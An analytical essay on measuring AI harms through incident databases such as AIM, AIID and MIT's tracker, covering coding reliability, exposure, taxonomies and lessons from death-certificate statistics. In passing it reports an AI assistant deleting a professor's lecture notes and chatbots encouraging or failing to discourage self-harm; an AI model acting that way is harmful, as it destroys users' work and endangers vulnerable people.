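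Repeating a test with the same model measures its consistency. In MIT's study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time across three runs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 69% of the time. A model that changes its answer a third of the time is a poor coder, but a consistent model may still repeat the same mistakes. Allmendinger and colleagues ran their two models three times on a fixed sample, and agreement (kappa) on which organization deployed the system ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, so reporting only the best run would have made the coding look much more reliable than it was.

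*RiskNet* measures accuracy instead of agreement. Of the items its software selected in the test, 95.5% concerned an AI risk (precision), and the software found 97.2% of all such items (recall). Those are good results for collecting relevant news, but software could do equally well on this test and still confuse hazards with incidents, because a warning and an injury can both concern an AI risk.

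Popchanovska and colleagues found an error that could cause this confusion. They used GPT-5-mini to extract statements about what companies and authorities did after an incident, then had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 375 of these statements with the original articles. It judged 86.7% to be faithful. Most of the others described the right action but left out a qualification or the source of the claim, and the errors were concentrated in non-English articles. If a model left out a qualification when summarizing an incident, "could have exposed patients' data" might become "exposed patients' data", and a later model could reasonably label the hazard an incident.

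The MIT tracker could be vulnerable to this problem. According to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, the tracker's software sent each incident to Claude Sonnet twice, and the first request asked for both a summary and the categories of harm. A reviewer who checked the categories against the summary instead of the original reports would miss any error that affected both.

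### How little ten incidents can show

After clarifying its instructions, MIT found that Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the two human reviewers on all five of its taxonomies. MIT concluded that the models were about as accurate as people. The pilot does not establish this, for two reasons besides its size.

MIT revised the instructions to correct mistakes on ten incidents, then tested the revised instructions on the same ten. The improvement may therefore not carry over to new incidents. MIT acknowledges this and plans to set some incidents aside for a later test.

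The comparison also favours the models. MIT compared the two reviewers with each other, but compared each model with the answers the reviewers agreed on after discussion. Suppose each reviewer is correct in 80% of cases, their mistakes are unrelated, and their joint answers are always right. With many categories, they will agree on only about 64% of cases. A model that is correct in 70% of cases would score higher than that while making more mistakes than either reviewer. A fair test would compare the model with each reviewer separately.

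Perfect agreement on a small sample would also be weak evidence that coders agree reliably. Two coders who disagree about one case in five still have an 11% chance of agreeing on all ten cases in a sample. The same is true of rare labels in larger samples. For example, Popchanovska and colleagues' annotators had a kappa of 1 for a label they applied to only ten records.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain a kappa estimate is. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports a kappa of 0.89 for 31 faults, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1. Its coders had an easier job than an incident database's editors, because they chose among only four technical causes and used rules that colleagues had already improved with a pilot sample.

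### A test of the incident or hazard label

The OECD could test AIM's label with the methods statistics offices already use to check cause-of-death coding. It would need a random sample of perhaps 300 entries labelled incidents and 300 labelled hazards. If coders agreed on about 80% of the entries in each group, the margin of error for each group would be about five percentage points, compared with 25 for a sample of ten.

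The sample should also include events that AIM rejected. If the models wrongly reject 1% of the roughly 990 events they discard each day, they miss about ten, which may be as many as they keep. At that rate, 300 rejected events would contain only about three mistakes, so the sample needs to be larger. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 20, and people could review it fairly quickly if most of the events were product launches and other ordinary news.

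Three people should code each event separately. They should read the full articles, in languages they know well, without seeing AIM's label, summary or explanation. Each would answer three questions:

- Did harm occur, with the options "occurred", "did not occur" and "unknown"?
- Did an AI system contribute to the harm, or could it?
- Do the articles describe an event, a standing condition or a forecast?

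A statistician could then derive the OECD's label from the answers by a fixed rule. Three other people should assign the label directly from the OECD's definitions. If the group that answered separate questions agreed more often, the OECD would have a good reason to collect the answers as separate fields. If both groups disagreed about the same events, the articles are probably unclear.

The coders would first need to practise on entries outside the sample and write a rule for each disagreement that recurred. They would need to decide whether finding a banned device is enough to show that someone cheated with AI, as in the Busan exam, and whether collecting people's facial data without permission is already a harm, as in the Delhi order. Even with good rules, they should still be able to choose "unknown", because CSET's annotators often could not tell whether harm had occurred.

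Everyone should code the events twice, first using only articles from the first four days and then using everything published within, say, 90 days. Comparing the two sets of labels would show how many were wrong because AIM stopped collecting articles too early.

The OECD could then run its own models on the same events, along with another company's model using differently worded instructions. It should compare each model's classifications with each person's, and reserve half of the events for a final test, without using them to improve the instructions. It should report results separately for articles in English and in other languages.

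The published result should include a table of the mistakes in each direction, because the two kinds change AIM's totals in opposite directions. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. If a test found that 10% of the incidents were really hazards and 20% of the hazards were really incidents, the corrected number of incidents would be about 9,359, only 1.5% higher than the published one, although almost 2,000 entries had the wrong label. The total would be good enough for most purposes, but anyone who looked up a particular event to find out whether it had hurt someone would get the wrong answer about one time in seven.

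## What counts as one incident, and what the totals show

Even if every entry in AIM had the right label, its total would not show how much harm AI does. National death totals are useful for three reasons. Each person dies only once, so statisticians know what to count. Rich countries register nearly every death. And the census measures the population, so statisticians can calculate a death rate. A town with 200 deaths a year is doing better than one with 150 if it has twice as many people and a similar mix of ages.

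It is often unclear where one AI incident ends and the next begins. Most incidents are never recorded in a database, and nobody knows how many people AI systems affect.

### One event or thousands

AIID records the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a single entry, Incident 101, although it harmed thousands of families. Paeth and colleagues describe the choice between one umbrella entry and a separate entry for each family. A single entry means that a scandal that put children into foster care and brought down a government counts the same as one offensive translation. Separate entries would outnumber all the others in the database and create a huge spike in whichever year the editors chose. That year is hard to choose because it is unclear when the discriminatory parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm to the families ended.

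Public health agencies handle a similar problem by counting outbreaks and cases separately. If 40 guests fall ill after a wedding and two of them die, the agency records one outbreak, 40 cases and two deaths. An AI database could keep one entry for the Dutch scandal and give the number of affected families in a separate field, with a range or "unknown" if nobody has counted them.

Repeated failures of one product are harder to separate. AIID has one entry for a Tesla whose sudden braking allegedly caused a pile-up in a tunnel and another for a Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. But Incident 711 covers a US investigation that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. Paeth and colleagues explain that reports of such crashes often lack the technical details needed to tell them apart. So one crash may get its own number while a dozen deadlier ones share a single number.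 AIM has the same problem. The OECD's *Tesla Robotaxis Involved in Multiple Crashes in Austin Despite Safety Monitors* (2025) is a single entry for several crashes and also includes an article about the growth of a competitor, Waymo.

McGregor and colleagues proposed "variants" to keep repeated failures from overwhelming AIID's editors. A variant has the same causes as a known incident, does similar harm and involves the same AI system. If facial recognition at an Israeli checkpoint repeatedly misidentified Palestinians, the first case would be an incident and each later case a variant. The third variant of Incident 50 would be numbered AIID:50.3.

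This saves work, but a product that fails 10,000 times in the same way adds only one incident to the total. Editors also have to know whether two failures had the same cause, which they can seldom tell from news reports.

A news story that combines many cases also complicates the count. The table shows five entries that AIM dated to 9 or 10 November 2026, and each entry adds one to the OECD's total.

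| Subject of the entry | What it covers | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Claude deletes a law professor's lecture notes | One event, after which the professor recovered the files | Incident |
| South Korean students cheat with AI smart glasses | Four cases in three places | Incident |
| An employee uploads committee members' photos to ChatGPT | One leak affecting 189 people | Incident |
| US employers ask workers replaced by AI to return | A survey finding about 19.1% of these workers | Incident |
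| AI may cost Germany 800,000 jobs | A forecast for the next 15 years | Hazard |

The summary of the smart glasses entry places the four cases in 2023, so a chart based on AIM's dates would show them three years late. AIM's four-day limit can also split one event into several entries.

### How a harm reaches a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, recognize that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition.

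Differences at each filter compound into a large bias. Suppose car crashes have a 90% chance of passing each filter and hiring discrimination cases have a 50% chance. About 53% of the crashes would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the discrimination cases. If the two harms were equally common, the database would contain 34 crashes for every case of discrimination.

The filters also change over time. The AI Incident Database's analysis of press coverage found that robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects between 2015 and 2018. After that, reports about self-driving cars kept increasing while reports about robots fell sharply, probably because journalists' interests shifted, according to the analysis.

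Booth (*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, 2026) reports that Atherton, the AIID editor, attributes part of the recent rise in incidents to closer media scrutiny. Booth also found that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer. Articles about a scam tend to name the platform where it spread, such as Facebook, but not the tool that made the fake video. A ranking of developers by number of incidents would therefore favour companies whose tools can't be identified from their output.

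Even past years' totals are not final. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives AIID's count as 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. But Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that AIID keeps adding incidents to earlier years. There has been the least time to add incidents to the latest year, so its total is the least complete.

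### Case definitions and exposure

Epidemiologists start with a case definition, a written set of criteria for who counts as a case. It usually specifies symptoms or test results, a place and a time period. A loose definition includes more of the real cases but also more false ones. England's 28-day limit for COVID-19 deaths was a case definition.

The next step is to compare the cases with the exposure. For a disease this might be the number of people living in an area, and for cars the number of miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues identify three things that a raw count of AI incidents mixes together, which can be written as:

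*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded*

If use of AI doubles, harm per use halves, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harms, the number of recorded incidents doubles. In that case, AI has become safer to use, but the chart makes it look more dangerous. The 55% rise in incidents recorded in AIID could therefore have happened whether AI systems became more dangerous, became safer or did not change.

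Driverless cars are one of the few cases where researchers can estimate exposure. Mengesha and colleagues took crashes involving injury or property damage from companies' reports to NHTSA, and miles driven from an industry association and Waymo.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 |

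Crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell by about 40%. The mileage for 2025 is uncertain because the association's figures stopped in May. Mengesha and colleagues extended them using Waymo's mileage and the average of two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. The 68% figure is a poor guide to mileage because it is Waymo's share of crash reports. However, the rate falls with either estimate alone, to about 4.4 crashes per million miles using 49% and about 7.5 using 68%.

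### A monitoring question in four parts

To make analysts state what they are counting, Mengesha and colleagues propose a monitoring question with four parts:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to count.
- **Timeframe:** the period to observe.

The question takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?" The first three parts work as a case definition, and the subject and opportunity together define the exposure. Medical researchers use a similar template, called PICO, to specify the patients, treatment, comparison and outcome in a clinical question.

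The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best evidence available. Official records are best, followed by a combination of partial sources, and then experts' estimates. If the experts can't agree, or their plausible range covers more than a factor of 100, the analyst should give no estimate. Finally, the two trends determine one of four categories:

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
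|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falls** | Concentrating | Receding |

A fifth category, "unclassifiable", is for questions that the evidence cannot answer. Mengesha and colleagues put deepfake scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies in this category, partly because attackers do not report their failed attempts.

A precise question reduces disagreement about what to count but does not eliminate it. When several people judged whether AIID entries matched a question, their average agreement (kappa) was 0.68 for a question about chatbots and 0.56 for one about injuries from driverless cars.

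### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues' main example is the number of conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. This number does not measure whether a chatbot caused anyone's death. The databases' counts were very different from the estimates.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
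|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID entries | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count for these entries | 2 | 10,014–110,025 |
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases left in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

A language model read each AIID entry and estimated the smallest and largest number of harms it described. Both entries from 2024 were about individual suicides. Of the 12 from 2025, six were about individuals, three were about safety tests in which researchers drew out bad replies, and three were bundled stories. Two of the bundled stories account for almost all the harms counted. One was an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, which measures exposure, not harmful replies. The other was an assessment of chatbot characters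 that seemed designed to promote self-harm and other dangers. Without the tests and bundled stories, the count would have risen from two people in 2024 to six in 2025.

Most of the 77 AIM entries reported the same few cases, the lawsuits that followed them, or the general tendency of chatbots to give bad replies. After Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and bundled stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries had risen almost tenfold, but a rise from one case to three is too small to establish a trend. Their own procedure for AIID was to draw no conclusion about a trend if either year had fewer than three matches. AIID had only two matches for 2024, so its rise should not count as support for the larger estimates, although Mengesha and colleagues describe it as consistent with them.

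Mengesha and colleagues based those estimates mainly on OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. To get from this figure to 12 million conversations, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that:

- the 0.15% applied to every week of both years and to every chatbot, not just ChatGPT;
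- about 18% of ChatGPT's users were in the United States, and its share of visits to AI websites matched its share of chatbot users;
- each of these users had one relevant conversation a week.

This gave 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. 0.15% of the December figure is about 365,000 people a week. Because the percentage never changes, the tripling of relevant conversations reflects only the growth in users and cannot show whether people became more likely to turn to chatbots in a crisis. The estimate also assumes that users of Character.AI, which is popular with teenagers, behave like ChatGPT's.

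The weakest step is the estimate of the harmful share, which Mengesha and colleagues based on OpenAI's test results. They assumed that chatbots gave undesired replies in 60% of relevant conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. But OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* repeats the warning. The estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably much too high.

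The fall in the rate is more credible than the totals. If the tests exaggerated failures tenfold in both years, the true totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations, but the rate would still fall by the same proportion. OpenAI also estimated that undesired replies about self-harm in real conversations fell by 65% after its autumn update, close to the assumed 60% drop (from 20% to 8%).

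The earlier drop from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%, is less certain. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but they rated a different set of conversations, and any two of them agreed on only 71–77% of replies. A smaller improvement would still lower the rate for 2025, but by less.

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating". They assume that their harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two and their exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5, and calculate a 59% chance that this category is right, a 32% chance that the trend is unclassifiable and a 10% chance that it is escalating. These percentages depend on rough guesses about the size of the errors, so they are not precise.

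The yearly totals also don't show that harmful conversations increased for most of the period and then fell steeply when OpenAI changed its models. On the same assumptions, there were about 133,000 harmful conversations in January 2024 and about 126,000 in December 2025, even though the number of users had grown sevenfold. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period. Monthly figures would be more useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a new safeguard worked.

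### Why one trend line can't combine hazards and incidents

The OECD's combined total of incidents and hazards grew by about 4,400 entries between spring and mid-November 2026, including about 1,300 after mid-September. The total doesn't show how many of the new entries were incidents. If the share was 63%, as it was for the older entries, about 2,800 were incidents. The number would be much lower if most of the growth came from warnings, such as one in November from the governor of the Bank of England about cyberattacks and a stock market bubble.

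A combined total of incidents and hazards can also stay flat when safety improves. Suppose that in one year AI systems cause 600 harmful events, counted as incidents, and 400 near misses, counted as hazards. The next year, better safeguards turn 200 of what would have been harmful events into near misses. Incidents fall by a third to 400 and hazards rise to 600, but the total is still 1,000.

Plotting incidents and hazards as separate lines would avoid this, and AIM's search filters make that possible. Stanford HAI's chart includes only incidents and peaks at 435 in January 2026. Growing use and press attention still affect the count, so the "consistent and sharp increase" Stanford HAI describes is in reported incidents and doesn't measure the danger of using AI.

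The OECD has compared AIM's entries with all AI news to check whether incidents are rising only because journalists write more about AI. The OECD's January talk, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), reported that the number of incidents was rising but their share of all AI-related events was stable. By September, AIM's front page described the share as falling. The comparison is useful, but news is a poor measure of exposure. If harmful events double from 300 to 600 while all AI news events triple from 3,000 to 9,000, the share falls from 10% to 6.7%, even if most of the extra news is about product launches and share prices.

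The OECD's February 2026 report on media trends has a similar limitation. It finds three patterns in its 14 themes' shares of coverage: increasing, intermittent and declining. These shares do not show which harms are becoming more common. If reports about privacy rose from 100 out of 500 to 150 out of 1,000, their number would grow by half, but the theme's share would fall from 20% to 15%. The shares also do not show whether a theme grew because more people were hurt or because more experts issued warnings.

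### Lower bounds and early warnings

Defenders of incident databases can reply that a biased count is better than none. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, because "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded". They argue that so many harms go unreported that even a database with duplicates probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most types of harm. Officials they interviewed said even a minimum would help them assess risks.

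This holds if each case in the count is distinct and someone has established that the harm occurred. AIM's three separate cases for 2025 nearly meet the first condition, but its 77 entries do not. AIID also accepts alleged harms, so its count is a minimum number of allegations until someone checks them. The figure of 110,025 is the top of a range that a language model inferred partly from two bundled stories, so it is not a minimum.

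A valid minimum can also be too low to be useful. If there were even 400,000 harmful conversations in 2025, knowing that there were at least three would not help a regulator decide how many staff to assign. Minimums for two years do not establish a trend either. Recorded cases could rise from one to three because reporters had started looking, while the true number fell from 1,000 to 500.

As with US maternal deaths, a biased count can still show the trend if the bias stays about the same. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this assumption when they compare two periods. It is reasonable for a source with fixed rules, such as NHTSA's crash reports between rule changes, but much less so for news about chatbots and suicide, because the first lawsuits led journalists to look for more cases.

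An early warning needs less evidence, because one well-documented case can show that a new kind of harm is possible. The two suicides that AIID recorded for 2024 were a good reason to ask chatbot companies how often users talked about suicide and how the chatbots replied, well before OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025. Such warnings work best for sudden harms that victims or their families can connect to an AI system, and badly for harms that victims cannot see, such as discrimination by a hiring system. Regulators would have to look for these hidden harms with audits and surveys, even if an incident database listed none.

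## New, empty and leftover categories

A zero in an incident database may mean that a harm is rare, that nobody reported it, that coders had no category for it, or that they filed it under a different one. Counts can also rise or fall over time because someone changed the categories.

### Risk categories applied to real events

The MIT AI Risk Repository now holds 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks, according to Allmendinger and colleagues. Its causal taxonomy has three fields: entity (whether AI or a human is the main cause), intent (whether the outcome is intentional) and timing (whether the risk arises before or after deployment). Its domain taxonomy sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

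Simon Mylius, who researches how to classify incidents with language models, used software to apply both taxonomies to the AI Incident Database (AIID). The database's *MIT* page shows 988 incidents classified this way.

| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unequal performance across groups | 219 |
| 2. Privacy and security | Leaks of personal data | 76 |
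| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information | 109 |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 283 |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use | About 40, together with domain 6 |
| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Decline in the quality of jobs | See domain 5 |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | Lack of capability or robustness | 261 |

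The WhatsApp fraud in Turkey, for example, would be human, intentional and post-deployment, and would go under fraud in domain 4.

The timing field is useful for risks, since a developer may want to list everything that could go wrong before release. It adds little for incidents because journalists seldom see a system before its release, and 958 of the 988 incidents are post-deployment.

Some subdomains are so broad that their totals are hard to use. Five of them hold 750 of the 988 incidents. The fraud subdomain also covers plagiarism, blackmail and fake sexual images, so it counts a student who cheats on an essay together with a man who extorts a teenager. This subdomain is also growing quickly, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* later counted 329 incidents in it. The tracker attributed 57% of all incidents from 2025 to malicious actors.

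The domains also describe types of risk, so none of them measures deaths or injuries. According to the AI Incident Database, Mylius therefore added a scale that rates each incident for ten types of harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since added three more types, including psychological harm. CSET's 2021 taxonomy already included psychological harm, which the AI Incident Database lists as the second most common type in that taxonomy, with 18 incidents.

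WHO's definition of a classification requires categories that don't overlap, but the MIT domains overlap. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's choice of domain with the labels people had given the risks in the MIT repository. The two matched for 83% of risks, and many of the mismatches were not clearly errors. One risk concerned AI-generated content that could spread false information, discriminate and leak private data. People had labeled it discrimination and the model chose misinformation, and either choice is reasonable.

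Allmendinger and colleagues wrote rules for the overlaps, which coders apply in a fixed order, much as WHO does for causes of death. Under one rule, a fake political video goes under disinformation (domain 4) if a campaign, a state or a named group made or spread it. If nobody has identified who was behind it, the video goes under false or misleading information (domain 3). Each video gets one category, but it moves from domain 3 to domain 4 if an investigator later traces it to such a source. Domain 3 therefore includes some cases only because there was too little evidence of who was behind them.

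### When a category has no cases

Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of the 24 subdomains among the 1,901 incidents they matched to companies' financial filings. If those incidents were a random sample, an empty subdomain would probably account for fewer than three in every 1,901 AI incidents, or about 0.16%. (This is a standard approximation for a count of zero, with 95% confidence.)

The incidents are not a random sample, because Allmendinger and colleagues started with 9,001 and kept only those involving a company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. This removed most scams, since the scammers were usually unknown. Malicious use fell from 43% of incidents to 8%, and system failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30%. A subdomain with no cases in this sample could still have some among the 7,100 incidents left out.

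Some subdomains are likely to stay empty, or nearly so, whatever happens. One covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities. A capability that nobody has used is a hazard, and the study excluded hazards. If someone uses it to build a weapon, the coding rules assign the case to domain 4 because a person drove the harm. Another subdomain covers the welfare of AI systems, but the codebook does not allow coders to record an AI system as the one harmed.

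A category can also be empty because of how a database defines an incident. MIT has a subdomain for environmental harm, which includes data centres' energy use. AIAAIC recorded smog from gas turbines at a data centre owned by the AI company xAI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* argues that this was not an AI incident, because no AI application caused the smog. An editor who agreed would remove such cases from the environmental subdomain, but this would not reduce the pollution.

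AIID's version of the taxonomy has 23 subdomains and lacks the one for harm from several AI agents interacting. Nobody could have assigned an incident to that subdomain, so its absence from AIID's table is not evidence of how often such harm occurs.

Smallpox shows how an empty category can be useful. WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980 but kept a code for it so that countries could report any new case. The absence of reported cases is informative because doctors know what smallpox looks like and health agencies would investigate a suspected case at once. An empty AI category is similarly informative only if someone is looking for cases and the coding rules would let them record one.

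Rao and colleagues found a milder form of the same mismatch when they sorted 869 AIID incidents by MIT domain. Researchers write a great deal about governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, but these subjects accounted for fewer than 15% of the incidents. Researchers may worry too much about these harms, or the database may undercount them, because they are slow and diffuse and news coverage tends to miss such harms. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, so it is a poor reason to delete the categories.

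### Codes held in reserve

WHO keeps a code for smallpox even though there are no cases. It also reserves a block of ICD-10 codes for new diseases and emergencies, and asks countries to keep these undefined codes in their software so that they can use one as soon as WHO assigns it a meaning.

WHO did this for COVID-19 in early 2020. It assigned U07.1 to cases confirmed by a laboratory, and in March it added U07.2 for cases that doctors had diagnosed without laboratory confirmation. Countries could then count confirmed and probable cases separately without waiting for a revision of the ICD.

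No code was ready for AIDS when doctors in the United States described the first cases in 1981, and the country's mortality statistics had no specific codes for the disease until 1987. Before then, coders put many of the deaths under a general category for immune deficiency, together with deaths from other conditions.

The MIT taxonomy has no reserved codes. If doctors began to report a new kind of delusion among heavy users of chatbots, coders would have to choose between overreliance and toxic content until somebody revised the taxonomy, and they might not all choose the same one. A reserved code would let AIID's editors publish a short definition and a start date within days, and merge the code into another category later if the problem proved not to be new.

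The GMF taxonomy in AIID is more flexible because Pittaras and McGregor gave it open tags, so annotators can create a new goal, method or failure whenever they need one. This suits research on unfamiliar faults. But an annotator who creates a tag in 2026 has not checked whether it fits incidents from 2022, so a chart of that tag may show a rise that only reflects when the tag was created.

### "Other" and "unspecified"

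A new disease without a code usually ends up in a residual category. The ICD has two kinds so that statisticians can tell whether to change the classification or train doctors. If "other specified" grows, doctors are describing conditions that the list lacks, and WHO should consider adding a category. If "unspecified" grows, the list may be fine, but the records are too vague.

AI taxonomies vary in whether they keep these apart.

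| Taxonomy | Known, but fits no category | Too little information |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | "Other specified" | "Unspecified" |
| MIT causal taxonomy | "Other" | "Other" |
| MIT domain taxonomy, as Allmendinger and colleagues used it | Nearest subdomain | Nearest subdomain |
| CSET, 2021 version | "Other", with a description | "Unknown/unclear" |
| CSET, later version | "Other" | "Unclear" or "maybe" |
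| GMF | A new tag | No tag, or one marked "potential" |

In the MIT causal taxonomy, "other" covers both causes that are neither human nor AI and causes that are ambiguous. This does little harm at present, because only eight of the 988 incidents have that label for entity. But news reports often leave the cause unclear, so eight may be too few, and the software may be choosing "AI" or "human" on weak evidence.

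CSET's taxonomies are the best at separating "other" from "unknown". In a field for the physical system involved, CSET's 2021 annotators recorded one case as "other: medical system" and two as "unknown/unclear". The later version has separate entries for "other" and "unclear" in the fields for a system's data and its task, as the AI Incident Database shows. Allmendinger and colleagues also separate "other" from "unknown" when they record who was harmed, but they offer neither option for the type of risk.

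The severity scale in MIT's tracker has a more serious flaw. Its lowest level, "negligible", includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. If a newspaper describes a data leak and doesn't mention whether the victims lost money, the financial harm is rated "negligible", just as it would be if an investigator had checked every victim's bank account and found no losses. CSET's 2021 annotators could mark severity as "unclear/unknown", and the AI Incident Database lists 16 incidents for which they did.

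### Garbage codes

A code can be specific and still be useless for a particular purpose. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates how many people die of each cause in every country, uses the term "garbage codes" for codes that don't serve that purpose. They include causes that are too vague, such as senility, and conditions that always have another underlying cause, such as cardiac arrest or heart failure. All 462 deaths recorded under heart failure at the hospital in Piraeus would count as garbage-coded, although the doctors may have been right that the patients' hearts had failed.

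The study's researchers reassign these deaths to more useful causes. Suppose a country records 1,000 deaths under heart failure. If fuller records for similar patients show that 60% of such deaths began with coronary heart disease, 25% with high blood pressure and 15% with lung disease, the researchers add 600, 250 and 150 deaths to those causes. The national total stays the same, but the researchers still don't know what killed any particular patient. They also have to assume that patients with vague records died of the same causes as patients with good ones.

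The nearest thing to a garbage code in the MIT taxonomy is "lack of capability or robustness", which held 253 of AIID's 988 incidents. It applies when a system fails at its task, which is about as informative as recording that a patient's heart failed. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models check whether companies' warnings to investors described the harms that later occurred. The clearest mismatches came from subdomains that covered very different harms. Their example was "lack of capability or robustness", which included both Tesla's faulty cars and its underperforming factory robots, so a warning about one had counted as a warning about the other.

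AI researchers can't yet redistribute these incidents as the burden study does. They would need a good sample of failures whose causes investigators had established from logs and other internal records, and no public database has one. For now, they could split the category by what the system was doing, such as driving, identifying people or giving medical advice, because news reports usually include that.

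### How bridge coding measures a change

Splitting a category creates a break in the figures, because incidents recorded before the split are still under the old heading. Statistics offices deal with such breaks through bridge coding. They code the same deaths under the old and the new classification and calculate a comparability ratio for each cause:

*comparability ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the new classification / deaths assigned to it under the old one*

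The deaths are identical, so any difference comes from the classification and its rules. A ratio of 1 means the change made no net difference.

The United States began using ICD-10 for deaths in 1999. Robert Anderson and colleagues at the National Center for Health Statistics coded about 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under both ICD-9 and ICD-10. The table applies three of the resulting ratios to the national figures for the last year of ICD-9 and the first year of ICD-10.

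| | Influenza and pneumonia | Alzheimer's disease | Cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability ratio | 0.698 | 1.554 | 1.007 |
| Deaths in 1998 (ICD-9) | 91,871 | 22,725 | 541,532 |
| 1998 deaths × ratio | About 64,100 | About 35,300 | About 545,200 |
| Deaths in 1999 (ICD-10) | 63,730 | 44,536 | 549,838 |
| Apparent change | −31% | +96% | +1.5% |
| Change after adjustment | −0.6% | +26% | +0.8% |

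Deaths from pneumonia seemed to fall by almost a third in a single year, nearly all because ICD-10's selection rules let coders treat pneumonia as the obvious result of many more conditions and choose one of those as the cause of death instead. Deaths from Alzheimer's disease seemed to double, partly because ICD-10 counted as Alzheimer's some deaths that ICD-9 had put under other forms of dementia. Adjusted for the change of classification, they still rose by about a quarter. Doctors may also have become more willing to write the diagnosis on death certificates.

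A ratio can be near 1 even when many deaths have changed categories, since deaths entering a category may offset those leaving it. A ratio calculated for the whole country may also be wrong for one age group, so a researcher studying pneumonia in infants needs a ratio based on infant deaths.

### ICD-11's store of concepts

Bridge coding measures a break after it occurs. ICD-11's structure makes some breaks easier to repair. WHO derives its lists from a common store of concepts called the Foundation, in which each concept has a permanent identifier.

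A concept in the Foundation can belong to several groups. Skin cancer, for example, is both a cancer and a disease of the skin. The list for mortality statistics puts it only under cancer, so that deaths aren't counted twice, while a list for dermatologists could put it under skin disease. Residual categories such as "other specified" exist only in the lists, because only a list must have a category for every case.

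A concept keeps its identifier if WHO moves it. ICD-10 classified strokes as diseases of the circulatory system, and ICD-11 moved them to the chapter on the nervous system. A statistician who has recorded strokes as strokes can produce totals under either arrangement. But the Foundation can't add detail that nobody recorded. If WHO splits a disease in two, someone has to go back to the patients' files to sort the old records between the two new diseases.

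Allmendinger and colleagues' data on AI incidents work in a similar way on a small scale. The researchers record the type of risk, the type of harm, the harmed party and other facts separately, then compute broader groups from these labels without coding the incidents again. This let them test how much their results depended on the groups. They found that 98% of "social system harms", such as disinformation and the concentration of power, were of a type that companies had not disclosed to investors before or after the incident. When they matched incidents to disclosures by the seven domains instead of the 24 subdomains, the figure dropped to 58%. For example, a company that had warned about inaccurate chatbots was now counted as having warned about damage to public debate, because both are in domain 3.

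### How AI taxonomies have changed

CSET changed its taxonomy without publishing anything like a comparability ratio. The later version drops the 2021 severity scale, which mixed harm with near misses, and CSET left severity to future versions of the underlying framework. Annotators using the later version count deaths and injuries, rather than recording whether anyone died as in the 2021 version, and they record whether tangible harm occurred, was imminent or was a more distant possibility.

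The later version is better, but its counts are not directly comparable with those from the earlier one. "Harm caused" in 2021 could include psychological and political harm, while "tangible harm occurred" excludes them. CSET could have measured the difference by having annotators code perhaps 100 incidents under both versions. If 40 had "harm caused" under the old version and 28 had "tangible harm occurred" under the new one, the ratio would be 0.70. This would be a rough estimate from so few cases, but readers would know not to interpret a 30% drop between versions as an improvement in safety.

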